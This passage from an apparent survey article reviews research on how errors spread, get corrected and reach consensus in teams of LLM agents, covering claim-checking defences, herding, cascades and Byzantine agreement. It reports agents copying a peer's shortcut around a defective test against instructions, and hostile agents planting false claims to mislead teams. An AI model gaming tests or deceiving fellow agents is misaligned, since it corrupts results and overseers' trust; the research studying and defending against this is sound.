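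REPA's advantage over direct regression was much smaller when predicting the size of the response. Its average error was about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25. Across ten topics, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. An engineer could reasonably use REPA to compare two designs, but not to forecast how many answers will be wrong, especially because it predicts changes in content rather than failed tasks.

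The scoring of these predictions also wasn't fully blind, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring model's input included a note on which error had been planted, with an instruction not to treat the note as evidence. Their later check of the scoring model used a different procedure, so it doesn't rule out that the note affected these scores.

### The 17-fold figure

People who want a single number for error spread often cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated ones by a factor of 4.4. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes both figures next to its theorem about failure rates, as if the figures measured those rates.

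The scaling paper calls the 17.2 and 4.4 figures trace-level factors. They estimate, from token use, how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. The paper also defines a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The misreading is also mathematically impossible. On Plancraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, a single agent failed 43% of the time. A team can't fail more than 100% of the time, so its failure rate there can't be more than about 2.3 times the single agent's.

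The independent design is poorly suited to studying how errors spread, because its agents never read each other's messages. The final step joins their outputs without comparing them, so an agent's mistake can reach the result unchecked without persuading any other agent.

Failure rates depended on the task more than the average suggests. Independent agents failed on 83% of Plancraft tasks, 1.9 times the single agent's rate. On financial analysis, centrally coordinated teams failed 37% of the time and single agents 65%, a ratio of 0.57. The tests covered 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The models ranged from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to much smaller ones. The results suggest that a central check tends to help on work that is easy to divide, but the ratios don't measure how far an error spreads.

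### Tracing claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' defence is software that checks every message between agents before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence, up to a fixed number of attempts. It treats all other claims as uncertain.

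The three modes treat uncertain claims differently. Speed mode passes them on with a warning label and keeps them out of the confirmed record. Balanced mode also checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarises for the rest. Strict mode checks every uncertain claim.

Xie and colleagues tested the software on one chain, one star and one mesh, and averaged the results over plain and official-sounding false claims. They compared it with three alternatives: agents reviewing their own messages, AGrail (which screens whole messages for safety), and a guard that restricts which agent may act next.

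| Defence | Runs whose result avoided the false claim | Runs that also gave a usable result | Average tokens in usable runs | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

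AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results clean largely by stopping the team from producing anything usable. Speed looks like the best trade-off, since Strict uses nearly three times as many tokens to gain five percentage points. Undefended runs in a related test averaged about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds, so even Speed probably triples the resources a job uses.

Detection without enforcement barely helped. When Xie and colleagues kept the screening but removed its power to block or return messages, 3.1% of results avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version still used about 35,000 tokens.

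The main weakness of the checks is that they depend on a trustworthy record of facts. Xie and colleagues built theirs for tasks whose facts they knew. A company would need such a record of its own suppliers, limits and test results, and where it has none, agents would still pass on false claims, with a warning label. The small language model that decides whether a claim follows from the record also makes mistakes. On a set of hand-labelled examples, it approved only 2.3% of unsupported claims, but it approved so few claims overall that one in five of its approvals was wrong. Results were worse in the star arrangement, where even Strict stopped only 76.7% of claims presented as urgent security fixes.

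### Giving one agent better evidence

Another approach, which uses fewer tokens, is to give the team a second source of information. Yu and colleagues retrieved relevant documents for each question and compared giving them to every agent, to the agents that start the work, or to one agent chosen with REPA. Giving them to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. With all three models, it was more accurate than giving them to the starting agents and used fewer tokens.

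Giving the documents to every agent cost nearly twice as much as giving them to one. It raised accuracy by 2 points with the 9-billion-parameter model and by more with the 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 4 points with the largest model.

These tests used inputs with no planted error, so the 19-point gain measures how much evidence helps a team that had too little of it. They did not test whether one well-informed agent would stop a false claim that is already circulating. They also did not compare REPA's chosen agent with a randomly chosen one, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to REPA's choice.

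Jamshidi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A single model answering alone had a factual accuracy of 0.79. Retrieved documents raised that to 0.80 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.82 in the other, while a three-agent chain without documents lowered it to 0.77. When a fact is already written down, looking it up may be a better use of tokens than asking another agent to reread the answer.

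### Estimating risk after the run

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each agent's answer is to be wrong once the team has finished. Its method, IE-Prop, infers from the messages how each agent used what it received. The method allows for an agent correcting a bad message or overruling a good one.

For each message from a sender $p$ to a receiver $v$, IE-Prop estimates two numbers: $a_{pv}$, the effect of the exchange on the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and $b_{pv}$, the effect if the sender was wrong. Nobody knows which is the case, so the method weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, $r_p$. The receiver's risk is

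$$r_v=\sigma\Bigl(\ell_v+\sum_p\bigl[(1-r_p)\,a_{pv}+r_p\,b_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\ell_v$ reflects signs of uncertainty in the receiver's own output and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The calculation starts with the first agents and works forward.

Suppose $\ell_v=-1$, which alone would give the receiver a 27% risk of being wrong, and take $a_{pv}=-0.5$ and $b_{pv}=1.5$ for a receiver that follows the sender. The receiver's risk is then 25% if the sender's risk is 20%, and 52% if the sender's risk is 80%. For a receiver that visibly corrected the sender, $b_{pv}$ would be negative, so a bad message would lower the receiver's estimated risk.

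Ganguly and colleagues tested this with teams of four agents running small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) and answering school mathematics, medical and web-based questions. They measured how often a wrong final answer got a higher risk score than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. IE-Prop improved this rate by about 0.05 on average over using only the final agent's text and uncertainty. In sequential teams, passing risk along the whole chain, instead of using only the sender's own uncertainty, raised the rate from 0.631 to 0.655.

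Scores varied widely around these averages. In hierarchical teams with the 4-billion-parameter model, the score reached 0.89 on mathematics. With the smallest model, it stayed close to 0.5 on medical questions, which is chance level. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, did better in several tests with the largest model. It assumes that a bad message can only raise the receiver's risk.

The estimates require no extra work from the agents, but training IE-Prop to produce them requires past runs in which someone has marked each agent's answer right or wrong. They also come too late to interrupt a cascade, because IE-Prop can score an exchange only after the receiver has responded. A company could still use them to pick out finished reports for a person to check or the team to redo, provided no agent has already acted on the answer.

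## Why does discussion often fail to correct errors?

A team of agents may catch errors by discussing an answer before acting on it. If two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4%. On the other 96%, at least one agent starts with the right answer, and the pair only has to agree on it.

Discussion can correct errors only if the agents make different mistakes, because two agents that get the same questions wrong can't correct each other. They also need something that helps them tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a document, a calculation or a test result. And they have to change wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

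How much more depends on how good they already are. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ before the discussion. Let $c$ be the probability that discussion corrects a wrong answer and $h$ the probability that it corrupts a right one. The agent's accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,h$$

which is positive only if $c/h > p/(1-p)$. An agent that is right half the time gains as long as $c$ is larger than $h$. An agent that is right 91% of the time gains only if $c$ is about ten times as large as $h$, because it has so many more right answers to lose.

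### Answers corrected and corrupted

Sakib and Das (2026) counted both kinds of change in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, answered multiple-choice questions separately and explained their reasoning. Each then read the other's explanation and answered again.

| Field (questions) | Phi-3: corrected / corrupted | Phi-3 accuracy | Gemma-2: corrected / corrupted | Gemma-2 accuracy |
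|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58) | 20 / 1 | 60.3% → 93.1% | 5 / 2 | 87.9% → 93.1% |
| Machine learning (110) | 6 / 2 | 94.5% → 98.2% | 4 / 2 | 95.5% → 97.3% |
| Networking (98) | 11 / 3 | 83.7% → 91.8% | 5 / 6 | 90.8% → 89.8% |

Phi-3's large gain in cybersecurity came from reading the answers of Gemma-2, a much stronger partner, and simply copying them would have produced most of that gain. Gemma-2's own results are a better test of discussion. Across all three fields, it corrected 14 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of 4 in 266 questions.

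On networking questions, Gemma-2 was about eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to corrupt a right one. Its accuracy still fell, because it started at 91%, with about ten right answers for every wrong one. Adding Llama 3.2 as a judge didn't help. It read both explanations and both revised answers, and its final choices were right 88.8% of the time, two points below Gemma-2 working alone.

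### What failed discussions have in common

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied discussion on a much larger scale. They gave teams of three to seven agents 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, the agents first answered independently, then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator picked an answer.

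The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of those runs went beyond one round. GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling of these failed discussions, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200. It found a recovery failure in 94.9% of the failed discussions, meaning the group didn't fix an error or didn't keep a better answer once it had one. It found a consensus failure, such as agreeing without checking, in 83.4%.

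The 94.9% figure is less informative about the cause than it looks, since almost any discussion that ends wrong has failed to correct some error. The agents mostly had each other's information but used it poorly. In the same data, only 29 of the 3,211 discussions (0.9%) involved an agent keeping useful information from the others.

To find out which errors matter, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 discussions that ended with the right answer. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error too. The comparison excludes the programming tasks, so its consensus figure for failures differs from the one above.

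| Error | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus failure | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

The last two rows are specific kinds of consensus and recovery failure. Persistent wrong framing means the agents kept working from a mistaken interpretation after someone offered a correction. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

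That conclusion is plausible, but the labelling exaggerates the contrast. For the successful discussions, the labelling model wasn't told the outcome and had the option of reporting no errors. For the failed ones, its instructions presupposed a failure, and it had to explain what had gone wrong.

The data for Pitre and colleagues' early-warning model allow a fairer comparison. They took 152 questions that one team had got right and another wrong, and had a model label all 304 discussions without knowing the outcomes. Premature consensus appeared in 134 discussions, about half of which ended in a wrong answer. So premature consensus may be a weaker sign of failure than the gap between 20% and 71% suggests. They didn't repeat the blind comparison for persistent wrong framing, which in the table is more than seven times as common in discussions that ended wrong as in those that ended right.

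### How right answers lose

In many of the failed discussions, at least one agent had the right answer at the start. Pitre and colleagues tracked runs in which a correct minority faced a wrong majority. The final answer was right in about 41% of these runs with teams of three, and in 12% with teams of seven. A larger team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but that agent has to persuade more of the others.

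Economists have a model of how sensible people can end up following a wrong majority. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a state in which a person's best action no longer depends on their own information.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt a product. Each has a private clue about its quality and can see the earlier decisions, but not the clues behind them. Ann's and Bob's clues both suggest the product is good, so they adopt it. Carol can infer their clues from their decisions, and two good clues outweigh one bad one, so she adopts the product whatever her own clue suggests. Everyone after her is in the same position, so later decisions reveal nothing new about the product.

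If each clue is right 70% of the time, and people follow their own clue when the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, however many people join. A vote among a hundred people who each used only their own clue would almost never be wrong. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, language-model agents also reach a point where they ignore their private observations.

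Discussion can correct errors because Carol can ask Ann and Bob what they saw. But this works only if agents share their evidence and give it more weight than the number of colleagues on each side.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the number of earlier recommendations alone affects agents. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose independently. Another sixteen populations of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and eight of these also saw the most popular songs listed first.

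Let $q_i$ be song $i$'s share of recommendations when agents chose independently, and $p_i$ its share when they could see the counts. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent choices did, for all 13 models.

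Models that reasoned before answering herded much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with humans is rough because people heard the music while agents read lyrics. The agents exchanged no arguments, and taste in songs has no right answer, so the experiment measures social influence, not error correction.

Peers' confidence adds to the pressure to agree in real discussions. *Herd Behavior* (2025) reports that agents switch answers most readily when they are unsure and their peers seem confident. In the agent discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, stated confidence rose by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale when the group ended up wrong, compared with 5.5 when it ended up right. Final confidence was 89 in wrong groups and 93 in right ones, so an agent learns little about whether its peers are right from how confident they sound.

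Agents copy each other's behavior as well as each other's answers. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes programming experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who told agents not to work around a defective test. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague take a shortcut that was accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. The effect depended on the model. Researchers showed Claude Opus 5.5 such a shortcut in 84 trials, and each time it recognised that the test was faulty.

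### When agents share the same blind spots

Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes discussion among them much less useful. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than one copy working alone. Shehata and Li (2026) report that, in teams dominated by one model family, adding agents made wrong answers more stable instead of making right answers more likely.

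Using different models can help, but models from different companies can still overlook the same things. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small biases in individual agents can grow into a biased consensus, and that mixing models dampens this effect.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

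Nine AI systems then decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some of that difference is expected, because the conferences had presumably based their decisions on the same human reviews. The fact that the ratings did not move towards human judgement is better evidence that the models were mostly influencing each other.

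### Debate against voting

If agents mainly influence each other, a team might do just as well by skipping the discussion and counting votes. Choi, Zhu and Li argue this mathematically in *Debate or Vote* (2025). In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent adds to these counts whenever it sees another agent's answer.

Take the simplest case, in which $n$ agents start with the same counts and all see every answer. Let $a$ be the count for the right answer and $A$ the total, so each agent gives the right answer with probability $p = a/A$. If $X$ of the $n$ answers are right, everyone's new belief in the right answer is

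$$p' = \frac{a+X}{A+n}$$

On average $X$ is $np$, and $a$ is $Ap$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap+np}{A+n} = p$$

The agents' confidence in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after a discussion equals its value before. One discussion may make the agents surer of the right answer and another surer of a wrong one, but over many discussions these changes cancel out.

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. An immediate majority vote is right 68% of the time because it combines five independent answers. If the agents discuss for one round first, each agent's chance of being right may rise to 80% or fall to 30%, and the vote is then right 67% of the time. In experiments on seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that voting accounted for most of the gain usually credited to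 debate.

The argument holds only if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. They are not when an agent brings new evidence, such as a document that settles the question. Suppose an agent with the counts above reads one message. A right answer adds 2 to its count because it comes with a proof or source, while a wrong answer adds 1. The agent's expected belief then rises from 0.60 to about 0.63, and such gains add up over many messages.

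In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found that discussing mathematics questions made groups more accurate. In the model he fitted to the results, agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This may be because agents can check each other's derivations.

In Pitre and colleagues' runs, accuracy also rose more than the martingale predicts, from 39% for the first-round majority to 56% for the final answer. Medical questions inflate this gain, because the first majority was right on only 7% of them, far below chance, so many first answers were probably missing. But the final answer also beat the first majority by 11 to 20 points in four of the other five datasets. In the fifth, Ethics, discussion corrupted four times as many majorities as it corrected, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. Despite the overall gain, two thirds of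 wrong majorities stayed wrong.

### Evidence helps more than extra agents

Pitre and colleagues compared teams that answered the same questions but differed in one respect, to find out what improves a discussion. Letting agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor assigning explicit roles had a significant effect. Adding a supervisor made answers less likely to flip back and forth but did not reduce failures overall.

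Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overrode correct minorities or failed to recover after an agent gave no answer. These effects roughly offset each other.

The retrieval result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that documents raised accuracy even when only one agent received them. But without retrieval, the agents in Pitre and colleagues' study had to answer from memory, so much of the improvement may come simply from having the necessary facts. Pitre and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the same documents, which would have shown how much the discussion added.

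Evidence also helps less when all the agents draw on the same source. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song raises this concern about agents that retrieve overlapping information. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested an unsupported conclusion. They accepted that conclusion more than half the time, whether the team decided by majority vote or through a judge who could read the original material. The paper recommends recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents don't mistake repetition for independent support.

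When each agent has different evidence, the team has to combine it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026, in a study summarised in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Most groups had trouble doing so. The best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. Making agents more suspicious of each other led them to dismiss correct objections, while keeping them open to each other made them easier to manipulate.

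### Spotting trouble before the final answer

A long discussion is one warning sign that the agents' answer is wrong. In Pitre and colleagues' runs, teams that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for teams that needed more rounds. Easy questions tend to produce immediate agreement, so this gap doesn't show that talking made the teams worse.

Pitre and colleagues also built a model to predict a specific error one round before it begins. It uses 40 features of the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as the size of the majority and how many agents have just switched to it. It doesn't use the text of the messages. They tested it on the 304 paired discussions, always on questions left out of its training data.

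| Error predicted | Warnings that were correct | Errors caught in advance | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after a disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after an agent gave no answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The model is most useful for the last error, but a much simpler rule does almost as well. Warning whenever an agent gives no answer catches 92% of these cases, and 74% of its warnings are correct. For the other two errors, 40–50% of warnings are false alarms. The labels limit how well any model could do, since two separate rounds of labelling agreed for only 81% of discussions on whether premature consensus had occurred.

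Premature consensus was about as common in discussions that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one, so even a correct warning of it is only weak evidence that the team is heading for a wrong answer. Reopening every flagged discussion could therefore corrupt right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Pitre and colleagues suggest checking the evidence when the warning appears, which is safer than just asking for another round, but they haven't tested whether acting on the warnings makes teams more accurate.

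## Can a group of agents be relied on to agree?

Sometimes which decision a team makes matters less than whether every agent acts on it. In CooperBench, a pair of agents never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed. Either agent's choice might have worked if both had made it.

Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. A solution must have three properties. Agreement means that all the honest members (those that follow the procedure) end up with the same value. Validity means that the value is acceptable, for example because an honest member proposed it. Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a result instead of stalling.

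Consensus doesn't require the agreed value to be right. The charger team reached consensus even when a wrong database entry led all four agents to clear model B.

### When messages can get lost

Suppose one agent has to switch a company's website to a new format at six tomorrow morning, and another has to switch its database at the same time. If only one of them switches, the company loses orders. The agents can message each other, but any message may get lost. No procedure can make both agents switch and guarantee that neither ever switches alone.

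This is the coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. In his version, two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the problem was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why acknowledgements don't help. The website agent writes "switch at six" but won't switch without knowing that the message arrived, so the database agent acknowledges it. Now the database agent doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived, so it needs an acknowledgement too, and so on.

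The proof is short. Suppose a procedure works after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message switches without knowing whether it arrived. Because the procedure never lets one agent switch alone, the receiver must switch even if that message is lost, so the procedure would work without it. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves the database agent switching without ever having heard of the plan.

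What the agents lack is common knowledge. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$" and $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$". Common knowledge is the whole infinite series:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Each message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, so no finite number of messages can create common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* states that, as a result, neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol, even if every message gets through.

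The result assumes that the agents are reliable, that any message may fail to arrive, that the agents must decide within a bounded time, and that they can't accept any risk of acting alone. It doesn't depend on how intelligent they are, so it still applies with a better language model.

Accepting a small risk makes the problem easier. If each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, the website agent can send the plan three times and then switch regardless. The database agent switches if at least one copy arrives, so the probability that the website agent switches alone is $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

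A shared record can also help. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base their knowledge on one common memory, the levels of knowledge become equivalent, and whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. If an orchestrator writes to ten agents separately, none of them can tell whether the other nine got the message. A shared plan avoids this if every agent can be counted on to read it.

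### When some agents can't be trusted

Now suppose that every message arrives on time but some agents may be broken or hostile. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way at all, including telling different colleagues different things. Let $N$ be the number of agents and $B$ the largest number that may be Byzantine. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical result, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists if and only if

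$$N \ge 3B+1$$

This assumes that every agent can message every other, that messages travel in synchronised rounds, and that receivers know who sent each message. It also assumes that agents don't sign their messages, so an agent can't prove to a third party what another agent told it.

A team therefore needs at least four agents to tolerate one Byzantine agent. To see why three aren't enough, suppose a lead tells two workers either to send a notice or to hold it. The workers must do the same thing, and if the lead is honest, they must follow its order. The lead tells worker 1 "send", but worker 2 tells worker 1 that the lead said "hold".

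Worker 1 can't tell whether the lead gave two different orders or worker 2 is lying. If worker 2 is lying, worker 1 has to obey the honest lead and send the notice, so it must send whenever it sees this pair of messages. But if the lead is lying, the same reasoning means worker 2 has to hold, and the two honest workers do opposite things.

Adding a third worker solves the problem. The workers tell each other what the lead said, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If the lead is honest and one worker lies, each honest worker has two true reports and one false one. If the lead is the liar, all three workers are honest, so they hold the same three reports and follow the same majority.

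Signatures would also have exposed the lie in the three-agent case, because worker 1 could have asked to see the lead's signed order. If some agents can't message each other directly, the network must also stay connected after losing any $2B$ agents.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. The four agents in the example succeed because they follow a particular rule, and four language models told to reach agreement won't necessarily follow it.

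### Agreeing on a number with nothing at stake

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can agree without such a rule. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the other agents' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run counted as valid agreement only if all the honest agents held the same number and an honest agent had started with it.

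The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Of 600 runs with no hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. In most failed runs, the group ran out of rounds without agreeing.

The agents would have agreed after a single exchange if each had proposed its own number and then switched to the lowest one proposed. They were instead prompted to look at what most of the others were proposing. When sixteen agents start with different numbers, there is no majority to join, which may be why larger groups did worse.

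Warning agents that some of them might be hostile reduced success even when none were. Groups running Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. The instructions without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest, so some of the difference may come from that reassurance.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. Groups reached valid agreement even less often, again mainly because they stalled, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. The hostile agents had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is how the three-agent team above is defeated. All the honest agents saw the same proposals, so any fixed rule for choosing a proposal would have led them to agree, though not necessarily on an honest agent's number.

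Ordinary code can prevent some stalls. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models exchange diagnoses until they agree or reach a round limit, and then the program returns a final verdict. The models can't deadlock by each waiting for the other, but a single model call might never finish. If all the calls finish, the user always gets a verdict, though the models may not have agreed on it.

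### Discarding the extreme numbers

Anand and Pappas borrowed a rule from classical consensus algorithms. Before an agent chooses its next number, software sorts the numbers from the last round and discards the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest. Suppose there are seven agents, of which two may be hostile, and the numbers are

$$2,\ 21,\ 23,\ 24,\ 26,\ 27,\ 49$$

where 2 and 49 come from the hostile agents. Discarding two from each end leaves 23, 24 and 26. The filter also threw away two honest numbers, because it can't know which agents are hostile.

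Whatever the hostile agents send, every number the filter keeps lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. The filter keeps a hostile agent's number only if it discards two others that are at least as high. The other hostile agent sent at most one of those two, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument works at the low end.

With this filter, fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, agreed in nearly 100% of runs. Without it, the success rate fell as hostile agents joined, even though agreement is possible in theory with up to seven of them. In one set of ten runs per condition, groups with two hostile agents succeeded once without the filter and all ten times with it.

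Even when no agents were hostile, using the filter to discard the six highest and six lowest numbers raised success from 60% to 100%, again over ten runs. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from showing each agent a tight cluster of numbers, which makes it easier to see where the group is heading.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 41.6% Berdoz and colleagues found. Anand and Pappas counted any run in which the honest agents finished on the same number as agreement, even if none of them had started with that number. Their agents also didn't have to vote to stop.

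The hostile agents were easy to defeat because they were told to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers. As Anand and Pappas acknowledge, an adversary that proposes numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter. If the hostile agents in the example send 22 and 25, the filter keeps 23, 24 and 25. A hostile agent that changed its number every round might keep the others from ever settling on a number.

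The classical guarantee also requires each agent to combine the surviving numbers by a fixed rule, such as averaging, whereas Anand and Pappas let the language model choose. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a statement after hearing another agent's. If an agent at $x$ hears $y$ and moves to $x'$, the weight it gives the other agent is

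$$\lambda = \frac{x'-x}{y-x}$$

In averaging, the weight an agent gives another agent's opinion must be between 0 and 1. If an agent at 60% hears 70%, moving to 80% implies a weight of 2, and moving to 55% implies a weight of −0.5. Dhayalkar found that models sometimes moved beyond every opinion they had heard, and sometimes away from the other agent. No form of averaging can produce either result.

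A designer can avoid this by having software also average the remaining numbers. The language models then supply only the initial numbers, which is almost all they need to do when nothing is at stake in the decision.

### Do stronger models agree more reliably?

Some groups of agents reliably agree on simple tasks. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to settle on either 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours. Groups running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, while those running Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67% of the time. No agent was hostile or started with its own number, so a group could succeed just because all its members defaulted to the same one.

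The same models did worse when agents had to coordinate on different choices. In one task, each agent had to join a group that none of its neighbours had joined. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 62% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58%. A shared default doesn't help here because it leads neighbours to make the same choice.

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested newer models, three each from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, on a more realistic task. Four agents estimated how many workers a company would need in three roles. All four received the same brief, and each also received one private fact. They exchanged estimates for ten rounds, with or without explanations, and the group's decision was the median estimate for each role.

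In a harder version, six agents had to reconcile the facts they held. Two of the facts described the same contract in different units. Another described a new contract, but a different agent held the fact that it had been cancelled.

Gao counted a decision as accurate if it was within one worker of the full-information answer in every role, and counted a group as agreeing if its members' estimates were within one worker of each other in every role. Each row below covers 240 runs.

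| Task and messages | Accurate | In agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate facts, numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Related facts, with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Related facts, numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Explanations mattered so much because the agents had to learn each other's facts, which are hard to infer from an estimate alone. In the purely numerical game, the agents had no facts to learn from each other. Whether numbers alone are enough therefore depends on whether agents only need to agree on a value or also need to combine information.

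The models differed widely on the related facts. With explanations, groups running Claude Sonnet 5.5 were both accurate and in agreement in all 40 of their runs, and those running Opus 5.5 in 38. The count was only 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 2 and 4 for the three other models. More discussion helped little, raising the share of groups that were both accurate and in agreement from 31.3% after two rounds to 38.3% after ten.

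Gao did not ask the agents to agree and requested low reasoning effort. The GPT-5.6 groups might have done better with an explicit instruction to agree. Their disagreement also matters less if the team acts on the median. In 30% of the runs with related facts and explanations, the median was accurate even though members disagreed, so the company would have got one good staffing plan. In those runs, the disagreement would have been a problem only if each agent had acted on its own estimate.

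### One message, two meanings

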